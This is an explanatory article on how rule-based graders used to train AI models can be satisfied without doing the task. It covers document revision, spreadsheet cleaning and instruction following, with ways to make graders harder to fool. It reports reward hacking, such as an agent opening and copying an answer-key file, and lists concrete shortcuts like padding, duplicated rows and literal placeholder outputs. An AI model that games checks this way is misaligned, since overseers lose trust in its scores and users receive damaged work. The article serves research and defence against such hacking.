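# Rule-based graders that can be satisfied without doing the task: how they are fooled and how they are made harder to fool

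## What is a rule-based grader, and why are models trained with one?

A rule-based grader is a program that scores an AI model's output by fixed checks. It may count the words in a summary, compare the number of rows in a spreadsheet before and after cleaning, or look for citation markers in a research brief. It always gives the same output the same score. Developers use graders to test models and to train them. In training, the score serves as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and many papers call the grader a verifier. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), RLVR has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

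A check usually measures only part of the intent behind a task, meaning what the person who set it wanted. Someone who asks for a summary of at most 50 words also wants it to be true and useful, but a word counter measures only its length. An output can pass every check and still miss the intent, and a model trained on the score can learn to produce such outputs.

### From output to reward

A simple grader can just compare strings. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a developer service that the company is now retiring, describes a check that returns 1 if the output equals a reference answer and 0 if it does not. A looser setting only requires the output to contain the reference. For more elaborate checks, the developer writes a short Python function that takes the output and the reference material and returns a number. Developers can also combine several checks into one score. In OpenAI's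 example, the model has to produce a name and an email address. One check allows misspellings in the name, another requires the exact address, and the grader averages the two, so an output with the wrong address can still earn up to 0.5.

Suppose a model is being trained to summarise a letter in at most 50 words and give the date of the meeting the letter confirms, which is 14 March. The grader returns 1 if the summary has no more than 50 words and contains the string "14 March", and 0 otherwise. The model writes four summaries.

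| Summary | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 45 words, accurate, contains "14 March" | 1 | +1 |
| 70 words, accurate, contains "14 March" | 0 | −1 |
| 48 words, accurate, writes the date as "March 14th" | 0 | −1 |
| 30 words, contains "14 March", wrongly reports that the meeting is off | 1 | +1 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that compares each attempt with the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, give the formula. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage *A* of an attempt with reward *r* is

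$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread around that average. In the table both are 0.5, which gives +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of the above-average attempts becomes more probable and the text of the below-average ones less probable. The adjusted model writes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

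If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The formula gives a rare pass a large advantage, regardless of why the attempt passed. When one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with about −0.26 for each failure.

### Accepted errors, false rejections and reward hacking

An accepted error, or false positive, is a wrong output that the grader passes, such as the summary that calls the meeting off. A false rejection, or false negative, is a correct output that the grader fails, such as the summary with "March 14th". Gupta and Joshi define both against the reward the designer intended. The false-positive rate is the probability that the grader returns 1 when the intended reward is 0, and the false-negative rate is the probability that it returns 0 when the intended reward is 1. They add that the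 intended reward is a choice. If a student model reaches the right number through faulty steps, a designer who cares only about the number would count the answer as correct, while a designer who cares about the reasoning would count it as an accepted error.

A false rejection withholds credit from good work, while an accepted error gives bad work the same credit as good work, as the two +1 entries in the table show. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show formally that training with a pass-or-fail grader maximises the probability that the grader accepts an output. That probability includes both correct outputs and accepted errors, so the reward can rise while the share of correct work falls.

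Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the grader instead of by doing the task. Despite its name, it is often unintentional. The model in the example may have misread the letter, and training would still reinforce the misreading. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) treats the grader as ordinary software with ordinary bugs and notes that a model can learn to exploit them without seeing its source code. Repeated scores are enough, because training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent.

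In *Who Grades the Graders?*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers with a text-extraction tool and copied the contents word for word. In another task, the scoring was at fault because most of the reward came from matching a set of expected files, so an agent could score high by reproducing the reference values without cleaning any data. The researchers recommend auditing the grader and the agent's conduct separately. An auditor can find out whether a grader can be gamed by feeding it bad work. Showing that an agent cheated requires evidence from the record of its actions, such as a log entry for opening the answer key, because a wrong output with a high score proves only that the grader is weak.

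### The case for fixed rules

Shi and colleagues list three strengths of programmatic checks: the same input always gets the same score, the checks cost little to run, and persuasive wording can't change the result. For example, a confident tone in the output has no effect on a count of its rows. When they gave their own language-model judge (a model that scores another model's output) three byte-identical copies of one output, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the program gave all three the same score.

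The cost of each score matters because training needs so many. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025), the paper that made the method popular, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million outputs, far too many for people to mark.

DeepSeek's reward for this run was the sum of two rule-based parts. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with a known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases, and a format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning inside the required tags. The model's average score on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek chose rules over learned reward models, which are neural networks that predict how good a response is, partly as a defence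 against reward hacking. It said that learned reward models are prone to hacking in large training runs and take a lot of computing power to retrain. In a later stage, DeepSeek used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked hacking.

Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but that on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. The errors there are mostly false rejections, caused by unexpected notation or formatting.

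*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a popular rule-based mathematics checker on answers that people had already marked, half of which were correct. The checker judged 83.6% of numerical answers correctly, but only 8.6% of free-text answers. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%, so the second figure presumably treats answers the checker could not parse as errors by the checker. Its reliability on the kind of answer its author planned for does not carry over to other kinds.

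People were drawn to countable standards, and ran into problems with them, before machine learning existed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management essay, Kerr (1995) describes an insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained and overpaid ones kept quiet, so the staff learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr names a fascination with "objective" criteria as one cause of such schemes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to AI systems, where a solution can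 be valid "in some literal sense" and still miss the designer's intent.

### Why documents are harder to grade than code

A grader can run a program to check whether it returns the right value for a given input. But the tests may be incomplete. Moya and colleagues give the standard example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker found a patch, known to be wrong, that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. In principle, the remedy is to write more tests, each with a definite right answer.

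A revised document offers nothing comparable to run. iris-axon-lab's *collab-eval* (2026), the design note for a small set of document graders, gives several reasons. The range of acceptable revisions is large, and careful readers disagree about which of two is better. A revision can also improve in one way and get worse in another, for example by becoming clearer but less faithful to its source. The properties that a program can measure, such as length, valid formatting or the proportion of passive sentences, tend to accompany good work but are much easier to produce. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, the DeepSeek team relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

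Office tasks differ in how much of the intent a program can check. Shen (2026), in *When SFT and DPO could not teach "don't drop the row"*, calls spreadsheet cleaning one of the few document tasks with a nearly fixed right answer, since the real rows that go in should come out with consistent units. In a text with citations, a program can easily find the citation markers, but finding them doesn't show whether the cited source supports the sentence.

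### collab-eval, a small collection of failures

Iris Shen's collab-eval, published in April 2026, is a test harness, meaning software that runs outputs through a set of graders and records the scores. It covers three tasks: revising a document, cleaning a spreadsheet, and supporting the claims in a research brief with citations. Rule-based checks grade whatever a program can count or parse. An optional language-model judge grades qualities that depend on meaning, such as whether a revision has introduced new claims. If nobody runs the judge, those qualities keep a score of 0.5, which means they were not assessed. A composite score combines the results, and certain serious failures cap it regardless of the other results.

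The main suite has 35 scored cases: 12 document revisions, 12 spreadsheets and 11 citation tasks. Nine of these are probes designed to fool the grader. Some of the probes succeed, and iris-axon-lab deliberately keeps them in the suite as a record of known blind spots that anyone can run. Four showcase failures are not counted in the 35, two from document revision and one from each of the other tasks. They are useful because a reader can easily see from the output, the check and the score that the check passed and the work was bad.

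The collection is thin evidence. The harness is one of several projects on iris-axon-lab, which is one person's site. Shen wrote or curated the 35 outputs to range from ideal to catastrophic, so their average score of 0.67 describes that selection and not an actual model. The "naive" grader scores shown beside the showcase failures, between 0.78 and 0.95, are illustrations of what a simpler grader would award, not measurements. No one has calibrated the judge's criteria against human raters, a step iris-axon-lab calls essential before using such a harness for training. According to the design note, failures of this class turned up repeatedly over three years of work on production systems, but it gives no counts. The cases therefore show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

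They also do not show a model learning to exploit a grader. Shen then trained models on the spreadsheet task five times, four times on good examples to imitate and once on pairs of better and worse outputs. None of the five runs met the standard the project had set for keeping real rows. Shen decided not to run the direct test, which would have been reinforcement learning with the grader's score as the reward.

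## How can a revised document pass every check and still be worse?

Suppose someone asks a model to shorten a report to 300 words, put it in the active voice and leave its claims unchanged. A program can count the words and search for passive verbs, and collab-eval does both. Leaving the claims unchanged is the hardest requirement for a program to check, and it probably matters most to anyone who will act on the report.

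### Length and voice

The simplest length rule passes any text of up to 300 words and fails everything longer. It treats 301 words the same as 3,000, so iris-axon-lab uses a gradual penalty, which lowers the length score as the text runs further over the limit. But a model can then pad a good revision with filler, lose a little on length and keep its marks for everything else. In one showcase failure, the padding takes a fluent revision past 400 words. To fix this, a hard cap limits the total score to 0.3 once a revision reaches 360 words, or 120% of the limit. A 355-word revision still gets only the gradual penalty.

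Lowering the cap to 301 words would close that gap but leave a larger one. A model can reach 300 words by cutting either the filler or the findings, and the counter gives both versions the same score. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes that checks of this kind also cover only what is observable in the output. Whoever asked for the shorter report presumably wanted the model to read all of it, but a word count can't show whether it did, because a summary of the first two pages can be just as short as a summary of the whole.

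To check for the active voice, collab-eval uses a regular expression (a text-search pattern) that recognises past participles ending in "-ed". It catches "the accounts were checked" but misses "the accounts were sent", so a revision full of passives with irregular participles, such as "written", "drawn" and "set", counts as active. A list of irregular participles would fix most of this, and a parser, software that works out the grammar of a sentence, would fix more.

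Even a perfect passive-voice detector would sometimes reward unsupported claims. If the source says "the samples were contaminated" and doesn't say by whom, a model can satisfy the detector by naming someone, because an active sentence needs a subject. A revision that keeps the passive is faithful to the source but scores lower.

### Claims that the source never made

Another showcase revision is in the active voice, under 300 words and better organised than the original, but it contains one invented claim. It passes every rule-based check. Its faithfulness score stays at 0.5, which means faithfulness was not assessed, and iris-axon-lab warns that treating that value as a pass in training would teach a model to add unsupported claims freely. Real models do invent material in this way. *CLEAR* (2025) found that when Llama 3.1 was asked to improve written arguments that cited references, it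 added more references that it had made up.

A grader has to compare a revision with the original to tell whether it is faithful. Suppose two reports are identical except that sales rose in one and fell in the other, and a model produces the same revision for both, stating that sales rose. The revision is faithful to the first report and false to the second, but any check that uses only the revision must give it the same score both times.

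Comparing the revision with the source isn't enough either, because an unedited copy of the original report would match it perfectly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, warn that a model trained to preserve a document's content could learn to leave it alone or to append copies of the original. The grader therefore needs to check the new text to confirm that the model did the task, and compare it with the source to find any damage.

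A simple check against the source would require every number and name in the revision to appear in the original. That would catch an invented statistic. But suppose the source says, "Roughly a third of the branches were inspected in May, and some of them may have filed late," and a model revises it to "Inspectors visited a third of the branches in May, and all of them filed late." The new sentence is shorter and active, and its figure and month match the source, but it drops "roughly" and changes "some of them may have" to "all of them". The grader cannot require everything in the source to survive, because a shortened report has to leave things out, so someone would have to list the claims that must stay.

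A language model can compare meanings instead of strings, but it also misses changes like these. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one commitment in each of 80 passages, for example turning "roughly 1.5 percent water" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models then judged two versions of each passage, one with the rest of the text unchanged and one in which another model had reworded everything around the altered sentence. All four wrongly approved the reworded version more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 12 wrong approvals in 73 to 60 in 77. In one wrong approval, it described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

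A short checklist telling the judges to look at qualifications, frequency and certainty, among other things, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points, but Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. In 20 of 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed, the rewording may also have changed something besides the planted sentence. Such changes should have made the judges stricter, so they don't explain the extra approvals. The rates apply to errors planted on purpose and are little guide to how often ordinary revisions contain them. But a report cut to 300 words is reworded almost throughout, and the judges did worst under that condition.

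### What models do to documents they edit

Laban and colleagues tested how much 19 models damage the documents they edit, using 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers to sheet music. They had each model make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original. The researchers wrote a parser and a scoring function for each kind of document, so that changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score.

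After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, compared with 50% across all the models. The share of content kept rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, and newer models have since replaced these.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly altered it in place. Counting items before and after an edit will reveal deletions but not alterations. About 80% of the damage came from the few round trips that lost at least ten points each, so a reviewer who spot-checks a handful of edits may well find nothing wrong.

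Language models can also make prose worse, even when given narrow instructions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, along with expert feedback on each essay and the student's own second draft. They asked three small models from 2025 to revise the first drafts. The models changed the original meaning more than the students did, and all in much the same direction. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked only to correct grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", dropped the "perhaps", and still concluded that America was not ready. This reverses the comparison and contradicts the conclusion, but the revision would still pass checks for word count and passive voice.

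A revision can also weaken a document's claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), twelve models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. Two PhD students compared some of GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but most of its added qualifications were redundant. If a model were told to leave the claims unchanged, even a justified retraction would be a failure, and a grader that checks only for exaggeration would miss it.

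Those rewrites also raise a problem for anyone who grades with a model. AI reviewers gave higher scores to the versions that answered a reviewer's likely concerns, and lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. A small group of human readers found the same rewrites harder to read.

### Older text metrics

So far the damage has come from models that nobody was training against these checks. Language researchers have long asked what happens when a simple measure of text becomes the reward.

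In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, a fixed rule that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. They compared three ways of training on 100 articles, with five people rating each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | Overlap (ROUGE-L) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
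| Imitating human summaries | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on overlap | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest overlap score wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about a motor race ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It also says that Jenson Button "has out-qualified", but the article says this of Hamilton, and Button never started the race. This summary scored 50.00 on a related overlap measure, while the imitation model's summary scored 41.58. A model trained on both overlap and imitation scored lower on overlap than the first model, but people liked its summaries best.

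Readability formulas are also rules, and even easier to satisfy. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Splitting a 20-word sentence in two lowers the first term of the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula from 7.8 to 3.9, wherever the full stop goes. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) took the output of a system that simplifies text and inserted a full stop at a random point in every sentence. The grade fell from 5.02 to 1.42, an apparent improvement of more than three school years. Two metrics that compare the output with human versions fell proportionally much less, BLEU from 0.237 to 0.195 and SARI from 0.363 to 0.361. Adding full stops to just 10% of the sentences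 was enough to give the system the best Flesch-Kincaid score in its group. The researchers made these changes themselves, without training a system to make them. They point out that the formula was fitted to passages written by people, in which a full stop normally marks the end of a sentence.

A grader that learns from human marks can have the same weakness. In *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Condor and Pardos tested a neural network that marked school students' answers about the pitch of a tapped glass. The network had learned from 781 human ratings and agreed well with people on new answers. They then trained an agent to edit students' answers until the network accepted them. The agent could delete a fifth of an answer or add a ready-made phrase. When all the available phrases were unhelpful, 84% of the edits in its most successful attempts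 added "sound is more dense", a common misunderstanding, often several times. When correct phrases were also available, the agent chose them 90% of the time but still repeated itself.

### Training on checkable instructions

Program-checked instructions are the current counterpart of these metrics. A prompt combines a request with constraints, such as a word range or a set of keywords, and a short program tests each constraint. The best-known benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 many models had learned those 25 without getting much better at following new ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 58 new types and 300 prompts (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions.

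Pyatkin and colleagues also used such checks as a training reward. This raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but lowered it from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which rates general answers to users. In one example, the prompt gave a mathematics problem about the price of flowers and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and several highlighted passages. The response contained only the keywords, repeated in bold. When the researchers added the score of a learned reward model for general response quality to the reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30.

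Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, describe a smaller case in which an instruction asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>, and a script checks for the brackets. A model can pass by returning the literal text "<<title>>". To measure how often models take such shortcuts, they wrote trap instructions that invite them and kept these out of the reward, so that training could not teach the model to avoid detection. When scripts alone supplied the reward, models took the shortcut on as many as 65.7% of the traps. In the main comparison, adding a language model to judge whether the response served the instruction's purpose cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%.

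Leading models had this problem by October 2026. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used three language-model judges to rate how well responses on IFBench answered the request, ignoring the constraints. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the response also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a widely used benchmarking firm, rates instruction following on the constraint score alone.

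Requiring a response to pass every check would not have helped. *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark, does this, so a model can't make up for one broken constraint by satisfying others, but a quality that no check covers still has no effect on the result.

Yoon and colleagues then trained five small model configurations on constraint checks. The average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Their remedy, CALIF, adds a measure of how natural a response would be if the request had no constraints. Before training, the model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. A frozen copy of the model then calculates how probable each answer is given the request without its constraints, and these two values set the ends of a band. During training, a response inside the band that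 satisfies at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1. A response below the band keeps only its constraint reward, and one above it gets no reward. CALIF sets an upper limit because an earlier version, which simply rewarded higher probability, taught models to repeat predictable phrases.

With CALIF, the constraint score rose less, to 34.64, and quality held at 4.59. That deals with responses that ignore the request, like the five bare numbers. It is less helpful for keeping a 300-word report faithful, because CALIF measures how probable a text is. A fluent sentence saying that all the branches filed late may be about as probable as one saying that some did.

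## How can a cleaned spreadsheet look perfect after losing most of its data?

A grader that compares a revised report with its source has to judge what sentences mean. Spreadsheets are easier to compare because a program can match them row by row and cell by cell. But the simplest checks use only the cleaned file, so a file can pass them with most of its rows missing.

### One table and four graders

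One of collab-eval's showcase failures starts from a table of 12 rows, three of them already clean. The output keeps those three and leaves out the other nine. Suppose the rows are contracts, and the person who set the task wants all 12, with every date in one format and every value in thousands of dollars. Three of the rows look like this:

| ID | Signed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C01 | 2026-01-12 | 450 |
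| C05 | 12 Feb 2026 | $1.8M |
| C09 | 03/04/2026 | 1.8 |

The first grader checks that the file opens as a table with the right headings, dates in the agreed format and plain numbers as values. The three-row file passes this format check. iris-axon-lab points out that a real data pipeline would load such a file without an error, and every later total would omit nine contracts. Shen considers this worse than a crash, because users notice a crash but trust a tidy file.

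The second grader also counts the rows, as collab-eval does in a check worth 35% of its total score. This catches the three-row file, but a model can still reach 12 rows by writing each of the three clean rows four times. One of collab-eval's probes duplicates rows this way, and the grader accepts it.

The third grader requires each of the 12 identifiers to appear exactly once, so the copies fail. But many spreadsheets have no identifier column. The grader then has to match rows using a combination of columns, such as customer and date, and proper cleaning may change those cells.

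A model can also keep all 12 identifiers and enter 450 as the value of every contract. The fourth grader therefore applies the conversion rules to each input cell and checks that the output matches, so the "$1.8M" in row C05 has to become 1,800.

| Output | Format | Row count | Identifiers | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 contracts, correctly converted | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The 3 clean rows | pass | fail | fail | fail |
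| The 3 clean rows, four times each | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| All 12 identifiers, altered values | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The format check is still necessary because an unedited copy of the input has the right number of rows and the right identifiers. Shi and colleagues found that weak checks can give scores above 80% to blank templates or unedited original files.

### Cells that no rule can convert

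The cell comparison works only where the grader has a rule for converting the input. If it had a rule for every cell, nobody would need a model to clean the table. In row C09, for example, the value could mean 1.8 thousand or 1.8 million dollars, and the date could be 3 April or 4 March. A misspelt customer name raises the same problem. Accepting any change to such cells would let invented values pass, but requiring the original would fail correct repairs.

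*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, concludes that current data-cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against invented repairs and against errors that build up from step to step.

One solution is to compare the output with a clean reference table instead of the input. *TabClean* (2026) scores cleaning this way, with three measures for individual cells. Precision is the share of the cleaner's changes that are correct, recall is the share of the erroneous cells that it repaired, and F1 combines them:

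$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a table has 10 errors, and a cleaner changes 12 cells and repairs 8 of the errors, its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.73. Precision falls when the cleaner changes correct cells, and recall falls when it leaves errors in place.

These scores are reliable only if the reference table is correct. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) describes a public benchmark case in which a cleaner restored a journal's serial number to the one in PubMed, the medical literature database. The cleaner received no credit because spreadsheet software had changed the number in the reference table. Training a model against that table would reward it for reproducing the error.

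Without a clean reference, researchers can plant errors in a table and check whether a cleaner finds them. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026), a study of 126 runs on three datasets, did this in one of its two settings. In the other, it only described the oddities in the original data, because nobody had confirmed that they were errors. A fixed data-profiling program detected the planted errors better than any setup built on a language model. That may be partly because of the kinds of error researchers think to plant, and the result doesn't show whether a cleaner handles the original oddities correctly.

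### Units hidden in the notes

Another of iris-axon-lab's probes converts the value column correctly but leaves the old notation, such as "$1.8M", in a notes column. The grader looks for amounts still in millions by searching the output for "$M". This search catches a column headed "Value ($M)" but misses "$1.8M", because digits separate the dollar sign from the letter, so the table passes.

A pattern that allows digits in between would find it. But a note might read "client first offered $1.8M", and the person who asked for consistent values may not have wanted anyone to edit the notes. The stricter pattern would fail a table that keeps this note. A model trained with that pattern could learn to delete notes, and checking the row count or the list of identifiers would not reveal the loss. If the person wants the notes left alone, a safer check would apply the pattern only to the value column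 and require the notes to stay unchanged.

### When rows ought to go

Cleaning can also mean deleting rows. The job Shen describes includes removing annotation rows, such as a line under the 12 contracts that reads "Draft, not yet audited". The input then has 13 rows and the correct output has 12, so a grader that requires the two counts to match rejects correct work. collab-eval avoids this by using an expected row count for each table. Someone has to work out that number beforehand, which is practical for 12 test spreadsheets but not for thousands of training tasks.

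Database researchers decide which deletions are justified in a more general way, starting from consistency rules such as "no two rows may give different values for the same contract". The table with three rows satisfies this rule, and so does an empty table, because it has no rows that could conflict. The rules alone cannot distinguish a properly cleaned table from one that has lost most of its data, so the amount of change also needs a limit.

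Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki set such a limit in 1999, in work on getting reliable answers from inconsistent databases. As *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* recounts, they required a repair to be minimal, which means that no smaller part of the same insertions and deletions would have been enough. *Exchange-Repairs* (2015) gives a version for deletions only. In slightly simplified notation, a table *R′* is a repair of a table *R* if it satisfies the rules and

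$$R' \subseteq R, \quad \text{with no consistent } R'' \text{ such that } R' \subsetneq R'' \subseteq R$$

A repair is minimal if no deleted row can be put back without breaking a rule. Suppose contract C07 appears twice, with values of 450 and 540. Deleting either row is a minimal repair, but deleting both is not, because one could be put back. For rules that only forbid certain combinations of rows, a grader can test this by putting each missing row back, one at a time, and checking whether a rule breaks. If none does, the deletion was unnecessary.

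The test can't show whether 450 or 540 is the true value. The 1999 work avoids that choice by accepting an answer to a query only if every minimal repair gives it. For example, the two repairs give the same number of contracts but different total values.

When applied to spreadsheet cleaning, this definition can favor deleting data over correcting it. Suppose one rule requires every value to be in thousands of dollars, and nine rows break it. Deleting those nine rows is the only minimal repair under this definition. Allowing insertions doesn't help, because changing "$1.8M" to 1,800 then counts as deleting one row and inserting another, which is more change than the deletion alone. The showcase failure would therefore pass as an ideal repair. A grader that uses this definition must also specify which kinds of change it allows. It could permit deletion only for annotations and for rows that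 duplicate or contradict another row, and require the model to correct units and dates in place.

### Five attempts to train a model to keep the rows

Shen's training runs show that models can struggle to keep rows even when nobody rewards them for dropping any. She ran the training on a small Apple computer setup and tested each model on two sets of tables. The regular set had short tables, while the stress set had tables of 15 to 25 rows, all real data that the model should keep. To succeed, a model had to score at least 0.85 for data preservation on the stress set.

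She used supervised fine-tuning for the four runs on examples to imitate and direct preference optimization (DPO) for the one run on pairs of better and worse outputs.

| Run | Main change | Preservation on long tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First recipe, which proved too aggressive | 0.20 |
| 2 | Gentler training settings | 0.25 |
| 3 | Half of the examples from long tables | 0.25 |
| 4 | Long tables first, then a mixture | 0.25 |
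| 5 | DPO on 80 pairs of complete and incomplete tables | 0.20 |

The supervised runs raised unit consistency from 0.86 to 1.00, and the format was valid throughout. The overall score on the regular set stayed above 0.99, so a developer who tested only short tables would have seen an almost perfect model. The preservation scores don't directly give the share of rows kept. Shen writes that losing half the rows gives a score of 0.5, but the showcase table, which kept a quarter of its rows, scored 0.

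Her explanation is that supervised training on finished outputs can't teach the decision that matters, which is to leave a row in place and continue. The examples contain many correct units but no text that expresses this decision, because preserving a row just means not deleting it.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and supervised training raises the probability of each token in an example, given everything before it. In a complete example of 20 rows, the correct continuation is another row 19 times and the end of the output once, so the example trains the model to continue in 19 places. It also trains the model not to skip rows, since the correct continuation after row 6 is row 7, not row 8.

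A model can learn much of this and still fail on long tables. Suppose it stops too early with probability *q* after each row. The chance that it completes a table of *n* rows is

$$(1-q)^{\,n-1}$$

With *q* at 5%, the model completes 81% of five-row tables but only 38% of 20-row tables. To complete 85% of the 20-row tables, it would need a *q* below 0.9%. A small set of examples may not be enough to bring *q* that low, and a small model may lose its place when it copies a long table. A limit on output length would also cut tables short, regardless of what the model had learned.

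Shen and iris-axon-lab reject such explanations because the same training improved the units, which they think rules out the training settings and the model's capacity as causes. But a model can get the units right in every row it writes, however many rows it leaves out. Repeating the runs with a larger model, more long examples and a higher output limit would be a better test. It would also help to check whether the incomplete outputs end with the model's stop signal or break off mid-row.

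Her argument is stronger for the DPO run, where the model learned to tell complete tables from incomplete ones almost perfectly within 30 steps, but its own tables got no better. The DPO loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the complete table relative to that of the incomplete one. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the incomplete table less probable, without making the complete one more probable.

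Results from a larger project suggest that supervised training can teach a model to keep going, though with difficulty. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on recorded attempts at office and science tasks. One habit they tried to teach was requesting pages of search results until an empty page came back. They tested this on 53 tasks where the untrained model had done it only with the help of specialised software. After training, the model did it without the software on 21 of them. Of the 28 habits they measured, the model learned this one least well. It was also requesting pages through code, not writing out each row itself.

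The same project gives Shen's view some support. Ye and colleagues trained the model on its own attempts, which a stronger model had corrected along the way, and this raised its success rate on spreadsheet tasks from 31% to 44%. Training it to imitate the stronger model's complete attempts lowered the rate to 20%. They suggest that polished examples rarely contain the situations a weaker model gets into, so it never learns to recover from them.

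Shen expected reinforcement learning to work better because it scores what the model itself writes, but she did not test this. If collab-eval's row count had been the reward, the model could have learned to repeat rows.

### What spreadsheet benchmarks check

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a spreadsheet agent with 4 billion parameters. The reward was 1 if every cell in a specified answer area matched a reference workbook, and 0 otherwise. On SpreadsheetBench, a collection of 912 tasks from online forums, specialised tools raised the model's success rate from 12.0% to 19.3%, and training raised it further to 23.4%. In Ye and colleagues' tests on a cleaned-up subset of SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83% of the tasks with minimal tools.

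The reward doesn't account for damage outside the answer area. It also rounds every number to two decimal places before comparing. Spreadsheets store percentages as fractions, so growth rates of 4.6% and 5.4% both become 0.05 and count as equal. Coding agents produced the reference workbooks for training, and these were screened by automatic filters but not by human experts, so some may be wrong.

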